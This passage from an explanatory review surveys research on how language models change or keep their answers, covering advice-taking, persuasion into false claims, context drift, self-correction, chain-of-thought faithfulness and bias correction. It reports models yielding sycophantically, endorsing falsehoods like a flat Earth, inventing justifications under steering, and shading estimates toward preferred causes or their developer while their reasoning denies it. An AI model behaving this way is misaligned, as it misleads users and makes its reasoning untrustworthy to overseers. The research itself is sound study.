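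OpenAI's GPT-4o showed the same bias towards keeping answers it could see, but disagreement almost eliminated it. Without advice, GPT-4o changed only 0.7% of visible answers, compared with 35.2% of hidden ones. When the adviser disagreed, it changed 83.8% of visible answers and 87.9% of hidden ones.

### How much weight contrary advice should get

Suppose that a model has confidence $p$ in its first answer, and an adviser with accuracy $a$ picks the other one. If the adviser's errors are independent of the model's, Bayes' theorem gives the confidence that should remain:

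$$p' = \frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a) + (1-p)a}$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $a = 0.7$, confidence should fall from 80% to 63%, and the model should keep its answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that when the first answer was hidden, contrary advice moved Gemma's confidence by 2.58 times the Bayesian amount on average. In this example, a drop that large would leave confidence at 37%, and the model would switch answers. Advice that agreed with the model moved its confidence by 1.1 times the Bayesian amount. The ratio for contrary advice was 2.44 for GPT-4o and 3.40 for the larger Gemma 3 27B.

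The formula also gives the point at which a model should switch, because $p'$ falls below one half exactly when $p$ is less than $a$. The researchers estimated where Gemma in fact switched half the time:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Switch if confidence is below (Bayes) | Switched half the time at confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Gemma nearly always gave way below these fairly sharp thresholds and resisted above them. The first row is the most telling, because an adviser who is right half the time on a two-way question is no better than a coin toss and should change nothing. Yet Gemma usually dropped answers that it held with 70% confidence. The assumption of independent errors is open to question in the other rows, because the prompt described the adviser as trained on the same data, but that doesn't justify Gemma's changes in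 the first row.

This oversensitivity seems to conflict with the results of Sadhu and colleagues, whose models handled evidence against their conclusions much worse than evidence for them. The results may differ because an adviser names the answer to switch to, whereas a model given a fact like "Block A is an exception" has to work out what follows from it.

Other work supports the link between confidence and yielding. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) had models rate their confidence from 0 to 5 during repeated attempts at persuasion. For answers that eventually flipped, confidence began at an average of 4.2 and fell round by round, and answers with lower initial confidence were more likely to flip. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* turns the link into a standard under which a model may be deferential or stubborn overall, but on average should not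 defer more often when it is more confident.

A model could meet this standard and still defend wrong answers. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that the confidence of models trained to reason at length was almost unrelated to whether their answers were correct (correlation 0.07), and attributed this partly to overconfidence caused by the long reasoning. A confidence threshold would therefore protect such a model's wrong answers about as well as its correct ones.

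### Talking a model out of basic facts

A model might reasonably be unsure of the latitude of Ban Pa Sak, but *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) tests claims that much else depends on, or that at least fit closely with other knowledge. The researchers tried to make models accept that the Earth is flat, the Apollo landing was fake, evolution is false, Barcelona is the capital of Spain, and 2 + 2 = 5. They tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

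The models first rejected the false claims. The researchers then pressured them without offering evidence about the claims themselves. Some messages appealed to friendship or trust. Others argued that a model merely repeats training data it cannot check, used the model's earlier concessions against it, or accused it of dodging the question. The researchers counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement about the true one. They did not count answers that admitted some uncertainty but still affirmed the truth, or answers that the model presented as hypothetical.

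Every model eventually gave way. The eight October models typically did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to the relationship were enough for all of them. Some of the February models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, rejected those appeals and gave way later, after conceding that they could not independently verify their own reasoning. The most resistant models gave way only after the researchers began to criticise how they argued.

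These results are weak evidence of how often this would happen, because the researchers ran each conversation five times and counted the model as failing if it failed once. They also grouped suspending judgement with endorsing the user's claim, although these are different responses. The argument that a model cannot check its training data applies equally to every claim it learned, so someone who accepts it might suspend judgement about the Earth's shape, as some philosophical sceptics would, but would have no reason to call it flat. In one conversation about the Moon landing, GPT-4o said only that it would be "reasonable" to accept the user's claim.

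The outright endorsements came in response to a script that included an instruction to declare the true claim false, plainly and without caveats. DeepSeek Reasoner wrote "The Earth is flat" after the user asked it to take a risk "just between us". GPT-4o went further and described horizons as boundaries and the sun as a lamp circling above. A revised belief could produce such a description, but so could a request for a story, and Sokol and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out the possibility that the model was pretending without saying so. A flight plan that assumed a flat Earth would be better evidence of a revised belief. The researchers did not run the same script on people, so the comparison with human core beliefs rests on other literature.

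### Drift during discussion and reading

Answers can also change over a conversation without any one challenge explaining the change. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) scored 300 conversations at each of five turns, and the model's verdict was the same at the end as at the start in only 31.5% of them. In 26.6%, the model began neutral or declined to answer, and ended by agreeing with the claim. Many of these models began by saying that they had no personal opinions, so some of the changes show models starting to state a view rather than abandoning an earlier one.

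*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured changes in models' stated positions and behaviour by giving them the same questions before and after they took in a large amount of text. In one task, two models debated moral dilemmas or whether to comply with a risky request. In another, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures and then answered survey questions on topics such as gun control. Behaviour meant the action or software tool a model chose when each option implied a position. The table gives the percentage of positions that changed.

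| Model | Debate, stated | Debate, behaviour | Reading, stated | Reading, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% |

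When another model tried to persuade GPT-5 by giving it information, the share of GPT-5's stated positions that changed rose to 72.7%. When models did their own web research, their stated positions shifted by between 1.7% (GPT-5) and 10.8% (Grok 4), less than after reading. Geng and colleagues think this is partly because research tools collect short excerpts and summaries instead of whole documents.

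The paper's abstract describes changes in behaviour and stated belief as aligned, but its results section describes them as partly misaligned, which fits the table better. In debate, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions much more often than its statements, and GPT-5 did the reverse. Over ten rounds of persuasion, stated positions changed early and then levelled off, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation got longer. Even if statements and actions changed at the same rate, that would not show that the same beliefs had changed, since a model could change only what it says about gun control and only what it does about single-use plastics.

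These percentages also don't measure error. A moral dilemma has no agreed answer, and a model that changes its position after ten rounds of debate may be responding to a good argument. Some of the changes may be random, given how often GPT-4o gave two different answers to the latitude questions when nothing had happened in between.

The reading results look more like drift, because nobody was arguing with the model. Stated positions moved towards the politics of the text. To test whether particular facts were responsible, the researchers masked the sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic, using three conservative and three progressive texts and ten topics. Grok 4 still changed 90% of its positions with 200 such sentences masked in each conservative text, and it also changed 90% when it read only those 200 sentences. For this model, either the topical sentences or the rest of the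 text was enough on its own, although the researchers conclude that broad framing matters more than information about the topic. DeepSeek V3.1 changed 16.7% of its positions with the full texts and 6.7% after the masking, a difference of about three answers across three texts and ten topics.

### What an announced change of mind can mean

Suppose the model in the Clinton example writes, "You're right, I was mistaken." If the user had just pasted in a biography, the model seems to have responded to the evidence. One could check this by replacing the biography with one that doesn't mention her birthplace. If the model still says it was mistaken, the evidence didn't cause the admission. If the user had only objected, raising the same objection to a correct answer, such as Theodore Roosevelt, would show whether the model had drawn on information from its training or deferred to the user.

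Drift is harder to catch because the model may not report any change. It can happen without any message challenging the model, and the latest answer may read as if the model's view had never changed. To detect drift, a user would have to ask the question again in a new conversation and compare the answers. When a model does report a change after a long exchange, the message just before that report may have had little to do with the change.

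Announcing a new answer can also affect what the model says next, because that answer is then in the context as the model's own. Gemma held on to its answers more firmly simply because they were visible as its own, but Kumaran and colleagues tested this only with first answers. If it also holds for replacements, a model that has wrongly given in to pressure may then defend the wrong answer with more confidence than it had a moment earlier, at least until someone objects again.

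## What reasoning before the final answer changes

A model that writes a chain of thought can write an objection to its first answer before giving a final one. It might write "Hillary Clinton", then "but she was born in Chicago", and end with "Theodore Roosevelt". If reasoning usually worked this way, it would be the step where a model revises an answer it recognises as flawed. But the model may also settle on an answer early and write reasoning that doesn't affect it.

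### How a written objection can change the answer

A model uses a fixed number of layers to process each token, which limits how much it can work out before producing the next token. It can get around this limit by writing, because a fact it has written down, such as Clinton's birthplace, becomes context for every later token.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested how strongly a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They gave five small models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a statement about a historical event contains an anachronism. For each pairing of model and task, they took 50 correct answers and replaced the reasoning with "...". In 18 of the 20 pairings, this changed at most 20% of the answers, so the models mostly didn't need their reasoning to answer correctly. They then replaced the reasoning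 with a version containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer. On the anachronism task, this changed more than half of every model's answers, even though three of the five models did about as well or better on that task without any reasoning.

Written text can therefore change the answer a model would otherwise have given. In this experiment the text was wrong, but a sound objection would enter the context in the same way. The experiment doesn't show whether models write sound objections to their own answers and then follow them.

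### What models do after their first answer

In early work on self-correction, a model answered a question and the user then prompted it to review its answer and try again. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) cite studies suggesting that many of the reported gains depended on outside signals, such as a failed software test or a message that the answer was wrong. These studies include *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, by Jie Huang and colleagues (2023).

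Since then, companies have trained *reasoning models* by reinforcement learning, rewarding a model when a program confirms its final answer is correct. These models often review their work several times without being asked to. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured what these reviews achieve in eight reasoning models, with 7 billion to 685 billion weights, on five sets of maths problems.

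Kang and colleagues gave each finished chain of thought to another language model, which marked every line that stated a possible answer or came within one trivial step of one, such as a fraction when the problem asked for the sum of its numerator and denominator. The model did not have to solve the problem itself. Human checkers accepted about 94% of 426 marked answers. The researchers counted everything after the first marked answer as *reflection*, and compared each answer with the one before it.

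Over 90% of the reflections repeated either a correct answer or the same wrong one. In most cases, fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The 90% figure combines failures to revise, where the model repeated a wrong answer, with cases where it confirmed a right answer, as a good check should. The figure also gives extra weight to easy problems, because the models rechecked those more. Qwen3 8B stated an average of 6.9 answers per problem on the easiest set, where 92% of its first answers were right, and 3.7 on one of the hardest, where 68% were right.

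The paper's accuracy figures give a better idea of what happened to wrong first answers. If $f$ is the share of first answers that were right and $g$ is the share of final answers that were right, the share of errors that reflection removed is

$$\text{net repair} = \frac{g - f}{1 - f}$$

This is a net figure because right answers that became wrong count against it. The averages over the five sets are:

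| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Net repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% |
| Magistral Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% |
| MiMo 7B | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% |

The two models not in the table removed about 8% of their errors. Reflection therefore helped all eight models on average, but left most wrong answers uncorrected. The effect also varied widely between easy and hard problems. Qwen3 8B removed about two thirds of its errors on the easiest set but only 2% on the AIME 2024 competition problems. Some of the apparent corrections on the easiest set may be marking errors, because the model that marked the answers was wrong about 6% of the time and only 8% of first answers on that set were wrong.

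These figures leave out any error that a model catches before stating its first answer. Qwen3 8B wrote about 7,900 tokens before that point and 3,300 after it. It could have corrected many intermediate steps before its first answer, and those corrections would have counted towards that answer's accuracy.

Kang and colleagues also tried to train models to correct themselves better. They fine-tuned two small models on worked solutions to the same 6,000 problems, varying how many of the solutions included a wrong answer followed by a correction. The Llama model followed a wrong answer with a right one 5.0% of the time when none of the solutions included a correction, and 5.3% of the time when all of them did. For the Qwen model, the rates were 4.1% and 3.6%.

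Fine-tuning on solutions with more reflection made the models more accurate, but mainly by improving their first answers. Models trained on solutions containing six stated answers scored about four points higher than those trained on solutions with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later reflection for 0.3. In two other models, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of first answers by 4.6 and 7.7 points, and the gain from reflection by 0.3 points or less.

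### Repeating a failure after explaining it

A model that repeats a wrong answer to a maths problem may not have noticed the mistake. Weatherhead and colleagues removed this uncertainty by telling models which of their answers had failed. They asked eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one of the test's best-known questions, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the ball's price is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Each new question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and it could not copy or closely imitate an existing test question.

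Each session went as follows.

1. The model wrote or found four questions.
2. Three of the eight models judged every question, including their own, and a question failed if any judge rejected it.
3. For each failure, the model explained what had gone wrong and wrote advice to itself, as keywords, an explanation or step-by-step instructions.
4. The researchers put one form of this advice in front of the original task, and the model tried again. For comparison, they also had it retry without advice.

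The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. Among the retries that failed, 85.4% failed in the same way as the original question. Many of these matches would have occurred by chance, because a few kinds of failure accounted for most of the total. The researchers estimated that random failures would have matched the original kind 74.7% of the time, so the evidence that models repeat a specific mistake is the remaining difference of about 11 percentage points.

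The plain retry is a better baseline for judging whether the written advice helped. It left 143 failures, compared with 146 after keywords and 150 after instructions. Explanations left 128, but their advantage was not statistically significant in six of the eight models. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come from having another attempt.

In one failure, OpenAI's o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads that is a standard question in the test. It mentioned the rule against copying, reasoned that the riddle was not in the test, and submitted it. On the second attempt it defended the choice and submitted the riddle again. It accepted the rule but did not recognise that this riddle broke it. Weatherhead and colleagues note that models can list the test's original questions when asked, so the case resembles a model that can give Clinton's birthplace but does not use that fact to check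 its answer.

The judges agreed only moderately with human raters (0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so some of the repeated failures may be repeated misjudgements.

### Answers that can be read before the text states them

Reflection might change so little because the model's answer is effectively fixed earlier. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used MMLU, a broad test of mostly recalled knowledge, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, both with four options per question.

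The researchers tried to predict the model's eventual answer at many points in each chain of thought, using three methods. They trained a probe on the activations up to that point. They cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately. They also showed the text so far to a monitor, another language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash), which gave an answer only if the text had already indicated one.

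On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the monitor took much longer to catch up. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the two slopes differed by 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. These are differences in the rate of improvement, not in accuracy itself. A value near zero means that the answer became readable in the text about as fast as in the activations. The contrast between benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS, whose slopes differed by 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

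When an MMLU question asked DeepSeek-R1 what the term "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe gave its eventual answer a probability above 90% throughout. The study's clearest case of reasoning that changed the model's answer came from another MMLU question, which asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe at first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probability it gave that answer rose to about 90%. Then the model wrote about the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

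Phrases such as "wait, let me reconsider" are some evidence of real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. In these, 2.0% of the reasoning steps contained a reconsideration, a sudden realisation or a change of course, compared with 4.5% in the other responses. This roughly twofold difference is a weaker result than the claim in the paper's abstract that such moments occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts in belief.

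The researchers also tested whether these reconsiderations coincided with jumps in the probe's confidence. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common shortly after a jump, but for GPT-OSS they tended to come before one. The results also depended on how large a jump had to be to count, so they don't show whether writing an objection changes the model's belief or reports a change that has already happened.

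### Steering a choice before and during the reasoning

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) gave two models, with 4 and 9 billion weights, a request and a list of tools (outside programs that the model could call). Before a model had written any reasoning, a probe could predict whether it would call a tool, with an AUROC above 0.9 on both benchmarks. The predictions became less accurate early in the reasoning and recovered by the end. Predictions from before the reasoning agreed with those from its end over 80% of the time.

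To test whether this signal affected the choice, the researchers steered the models towards or away from calling a tool. These are the shares of choices that changed at the strongest setting, with 100 examples for each figure:

| Model and benchmark | Tool call dropped | Tool call added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3 4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1 9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
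| GLM-Z1 9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none of the choices, so the effect did not come from disturbing the model in general.

The reasoning often justified the new choice. Asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3 normally wrote that it could not play songs. Under steering, it wrote this again, then wrote that the correct action was to set the volume to 100, and did so. Two language models compared the responses with and without steering. On When2Call, they classified 58 of the cases in which steering had made Qwen3 add a tool call the same way. They labelled 53 of these as inventing facts, settings or user intentions to support the call. Cox and colleagues saw similar justifications when they steered models towards wrong answers. One model supported its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball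 player.

Neither experiment shows that the choice was final before the reasoning began. Both teams derived the steering direction from activations before the reasoning, but they kept steering while the model wrote, so the intervention could affect every sentence. Qwen3 was easier to steer with reasoning than without. On When2Call, the same intervention added a tool call in 62% of cases with reasoning on and 29% with it off. This may be because a longer response gives the intervention more tokens to act on, and each sentence it changes becomes context for the next. Whatever the cause, reasoning did not help the model notice and resist a choice that had no good support.

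### Whether a readable answer is a decision

A probe that predicts the final answer may be detecting a feature of the question rather than a decision. For example, some When2Call requests come with no tools, so the tool-call probe may succeed partly by detecting which tools, if any, are listed.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) suggest in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that a probe might instead detect the candidate the model is about to name, whether or not the model will settle on it. A chain of thought that weighs several candidates has to name them, and just before each name, the activations must contain what the model needs to write it.

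To separate the next candidate a model would name from its final answer, the researchers used puzzles with several candidate answers. They trained one probe to predict the next candidate named and another, of the same design, to predict the final answer. Both probes used activations from the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet mentioned the right one. The researchers analysed only runs that ended in the right answer, so the two targets always differed.

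| Model | Next candidate (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

In Qwen3.5, the probe could identify the next name almost perfectly, but it did barely better than chance on the final answer until the model was about to write it. Its accuracy on that answer rose from 18% sixteen tokens before it first appeared in the conclusion to 86% one token before.

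In an exploratory test, Han and colleagues replaced the activations just before one candidate's name with those from just before another's. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position. But its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, about as often as with no replacement. At least in these puzzles, then, changing the name the model is about to give can have little effect on its final answer.

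The objection does not explain all early readable answers. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B on MMLU with a probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*, the model's final answer was easier to read than the next option mentioned. The final answer was also readable before the model had referred to any option by letter. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time, so it was detecting the model's own answer rather than the correct one. The task, model and type of probe all differed from those in the puzzle experiment, and the researchers could not determine which difference reversed the result.

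The early answers that Boppana and colleagues found on easy questions therefore probably reflect more than the next word. When they stopped the model early and forced it to answer, it gave the same answer, which also supports this. But knowing what a model would answer now does not show that later reasoning couldn't change it. On the Python question, the probe predicted the wrong answer with about 90% confidence before the model wrote down the relevant difference.

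The anachronism task provides the strongest evidence that an answer can be almost perfectly predictable before the reasoning and still be open to revision. Cox and colleagues' probes predicted each model's answer before the reasoning with an AUROC of at least 0.988, yet inserting misleading reasoning still changed more than half of the answers. If a model rarely changes such an answer, this may be because it seldom writes anything that counts against the answer.

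### Whether reasoning favours the belief it started from

It is hard to tell from one chain of thought whether a model is favouring its existing belief. A model that starts 70% confident and ends at 80% may have found a good argument. But if a model nearly always becomes more confident in what it already believes, something other than the evidence is probably causing the change.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, base a test on this idea. Suppose that an agent assigns a claim $h$ a probability $P(h)$ and is about to see some evidence, which could take any of several forms $e$. If the agent updates by Bayes' theorem, the average of its possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely it thinks each piece of evidence is, equals its current belief:

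$$\sum_e P(e)\,P(h \mid e) = P(h)$$

The agent may well change its mind, but it cannot expect its confidence to move in a particular direction. If it expected to end up 80% confident, it would already have reason to be 80% confident. A sequence with this property is called a *martingale*. The same requirement applies to reasoning if we treat each new argument as evidence.

To test for it, the researchers collect many questions and regress the change in belief on the belief at the start:

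$$b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 b_{\text{before}} + \varepsilon$$

The Martingale Score is the estimated slope $\beta_1$, which should be zero. Suppose that beliefs starting at 0.7 move to 0.8 on average and beliefs starting at 0.3 move to 0.2. The changes are +0.1 and −0.1, so the slope is

$$\beta_1 = \frac{0.1 - (-0.1)}{0.7 - 0.3} = 0.5$$

A positive slope like this means that reasoning strengthens whatever the model already leaned towards, which He and colleagues call *belief entrenchment*. A negative slope would mean that beliefs tend to move back towards the middle.

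They tested six models on forecasting questions, on contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and on whether a machine-learning conference would accept a paper given its abstract and reviews. GPT-4o read the reasoning and rated the belief expressed at each step from 0 to 1. These are the scores for ordinary chains of thought with no special instructions:

| Model | Forecasting | Contested opinions | Paper review |
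|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

All of these except GPT-4o's forecasting score differ significantly from zero. Across all the instructions tested, 51 of the 54 scores for chains of thought were positive, with averages of 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper review and 0.103 for contested opinions. The scores are much smaller than 0.5 because each measures one step of reasoning, but they can add up over several steps. If the slope stayed at 0.1 for five steps, beliefs that began 40 percentage points apart would end about 64 points apart.

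A model can get a positive score without being biased if it starts out too cautious, for example by saying 70% when the arguments it already knows justify 80%. Its belief would then move predictably away from 50% as it reasoned, and become more accurate. The forecasting results count against this explanation, because the combinations of model and instructions with scores further from zero tended to make worse predictions. On the researchers' fitted line for chains of thought, a score of zero went with forecasts slightly better than always saying 50%, and a score of 0.04 with forecasts slightly worse. The researchers could not show the same link for paper review, and contested opinions have no agreed answers to check.

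The ratings are a further weakness because GPT-4o and the two human raters all judged confidence from the text. GPT-4o's ratings correlated well with the human ratings (0.88 and 0.72), but a long argument for one side can sound more confident than a short one, even if the rated model's other answers and actions would show no change in its belief.

He and colleagues also tried to change the effect with instructions. The average score was 0.075 with no instruction and 0.082 when models were told to hold on to their initial view. It was 0.072 when they were told to think critically and challenge that view, almost the same as with no instruction. Having a model debate a copy of itself that took the opposite side worked better on forecasting questions, where none of the 18 debate scores differed significantly from zero. On paper review, though, most scores were higher in debate than in ordinary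 reasoning.

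## Biases a model can describe but not remove

The Clinton error is a single claim, so a model can correct it by giving another name. Other flaws are influences on an answer, as when a model recommends approving a loan partly because of the applicant's gender. If the user asks, the model can say that gender should not count, but it has no false statement to withdraw, and approving the loan may be right anyway. To remove the influence, the model would have to work out what it would have answered without knowing the applicant's gender.

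### Deciding as if one did not know

People who know how something turned out are bad at judging what they would have thought beforehand, and nobody can make them forget the outcome to check a particular case. A researcher can check a language model by running the same weights on the same prompt with that information left out.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, did this with Qwen2.5 7B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They wrote 65 scenarios that call for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as a loan or a promotion, where "yes" favours the person. Each scenario had eight versions, covering two genders and four racial groups, and a blinded version that mentioned neither and used "they". The researchers measured each response as

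$$r = \log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}$$

so that zero means "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and each extra point multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.7. The table gives the average distance between a model's response when it knew the person's race and gender and its blinded response.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
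| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Judge only a redacted version in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the models further from their blinded answers, and asking directly for the simulation moved them furthest. In the last condition, the conversation included an accurate redacted scenario, but it still included the original.

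The instructions did better on average differences between groups, which they mostly reduced. In the last condition, race and gender no longer had a significant effect. A model can therefore treat groups more equally on average while its individual decisions move further from those it would have made without knowing race or gender. One reason is that some instructions made "yes" more likely for everyone. Another is that a model can overcorrect. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 points, but when asked to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's gender, it favoured women by 1.95 points.

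These distances do not measure how many decisions changed. A model that moves from 8 to 12 on this scale still outputs "yes" almost every time. Some of the extra distance may also come from the instruction itself, which could change the answer even in a prompt with no race or gender to ignore.

### Asking a copy that lacks the information

Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves and reading its reply. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used the tool in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%, but both almost never used it when told only not to discriminate. Their redactions under the "ignore" instruction were also incomplete, leaving gendered pronouns in 33% of GPT-4.1's calls and 78% of Qwen's.

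To test how the models would use a properly blinded answer, the researchers wrote a correct call and the copy's reply into the conversation. Both models mostly adopted the reply. Their responses were closer to the blinded ones than they had been with no instruction, and no significant preference for any group remained.

A second experiment tested whether models favour the user's side in a dispute. The researchers wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about washing up, and gave both sides' accounts in full. Only the order and the labels "my side" and "their side" varied, and the model had to answer "You" or "Them". Labelling a position as the user's raised support for it by 16.1 points in Qwen and 9.3 in GPT-4.1. No instruction reduced Qwen's bias below 11 points. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic biased it against the user by 5.9 points.

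Here the blinded copy saw "Person D" and "Person Q" instead. The models usually followed its verdict, but did so more often when it favoured the user (94% against 89% for Qwen, 83% against 76% for GPT-4.1). The paper gives Qwen's overall rate as 85%, which is lower than both of the Qwen figures above, so the exact numbers may be unreliable. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes *knowingly* sycophantic, because they had an unbiased answer and overrode it in the user's favour.

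The models did have that answer, but this is weaker evidence of intent than it seems. They also overrode the copy when it sided with the user, in 6% of cases for Qwen and 17% for GPT-4.1, so only the excess of five to seven percentage points suggests favouritism. A model that finds an account more convincing under the label "my side" might also reject the copy's verdict because it seems wrong, without recognising that the label made it seem so.

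### When the influence is the model's own values

The models in these experiments answered in one word. Reasoning models have room to notice an influence and correct for it, and Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, tested whether they do. In one task, the user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of, for example, the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user adds that an estimate above some threshold will trigger a donation to a good cause, and any other estimate a donation to a bad one. The threshold is the median of the model's own estimates without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet would land on each side half the time. The researchers also reversed the rule and averaged the results. If $p$ is the share of estimates on the side that helps the good cause,

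$$\text{bias} = 2(p - 0.5)$$

A bias of 0.8 means 90% of the estimates helped the good cause. This would happen if the bet decided 80% of the answers and the other 20% split evenly, but a smaller shift in every answer could also produce it. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, and GPT-5.6 scored 0.16.

The bias is hard to see in any one answer. In one run, the good cause would benefit if Claude Opus 4.6 estimated fewer than 40 million spots. According to a summary of its reasoning, the model resolved to ignore the bet, assumed 450 spots per giraffe and reached 54 million. It then tried 400 spots, which gave 48 million, and called this its honest answer however the question was framed. It went on to try 350 and then 300, which gave 36 million, and stopped there. Any of these assumptions might be reasonable, but the model kept lowering them until its estimate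 fell below 40 million.

Betley and colleagues had another model classify the reasoning by whether it admitted the bias, mentioned that bias was possible, did not mention it or denied it. They could not tell which individual answers the bet had affected, so they attributed as much of the bias as possible to the answers with the most open reasoning. Even on this generous assumption, much of the Claude models' bias had to come from answers whose reasoning denied it. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 often admitted that they were aiming for the good cause. For closed models the researchers mostly had only summaries of the reasoning, but the full reasoning they checked for Claude Opus 4.8 almost never acknowledged the influence.

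A denial here is often a statement of intent, such as "I should just give my best estimate". The model may be trying to do that but unable to detect that it is failing. The researchers also suggest that training may have penalised admissions, which would teach models to leave them out.

Naming a conflict of interest does not remove its effect either. In another task, a user choosing between an interesting job and a better-paid but duller one asked for relevant research papers. Claude Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in its reasoning in 58% of responses when the duller job was at Anthropic, its developer. Yet it cited a paper on how employees can make their work more interesting in 50% of those responses, compared with 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. The GPT models showed no such bias, but they may have had no preference for OpenAI.

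The researchers infer most of these values from the behaviour itself, and the inference is uncertain. In the giraffe task, the bias was at or near its highest when the only consequence was that the user and a friend had to run 200 metres naked. The researchers also developed most of the tasks on Claude models, so the results are a poor basis for ranking companies.

### Why removing the input works better than an instruction

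Let $r(x)$ be a model's response to a scenario without the person's gender $g$, and $r(x,g)$ its response with it. The influence of gender is the difference

$$d = r(x,g) - r(x)$$

A model that has read the gender computes $r(x,g)$. To correct its answer it needs $d$, which it cannot get by subtraction because it has not computed $r(x)$. If it knows that models can be biased by gender, it can infer only that $d$ may not be zero. The size and even the direction of $d$ can vary between scenarios, so a general correction will be too small in some cases and too large in others, as in the scholarship example.

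When a model is told to ignore gender, the word "she" stays in the context and can still affect the response. The blinded copy computes $r(x)$ directly, so nobody has to estimate $d$.

Betley and colleagues found the same difference in a grading task. Coding agents had to pick the best of four answers from a file that attributed them to different models, although one model had written them all. The agents favoured answers attributed to more capable models. When the researchers told them to load only the columns appropriate for a fair assessment, Claude Code stopped showing this bias but OpenAI's Codex did not. The bias disappeared in both when the researchers told them to load only the questions and answers, because this kept the model names out of the context.

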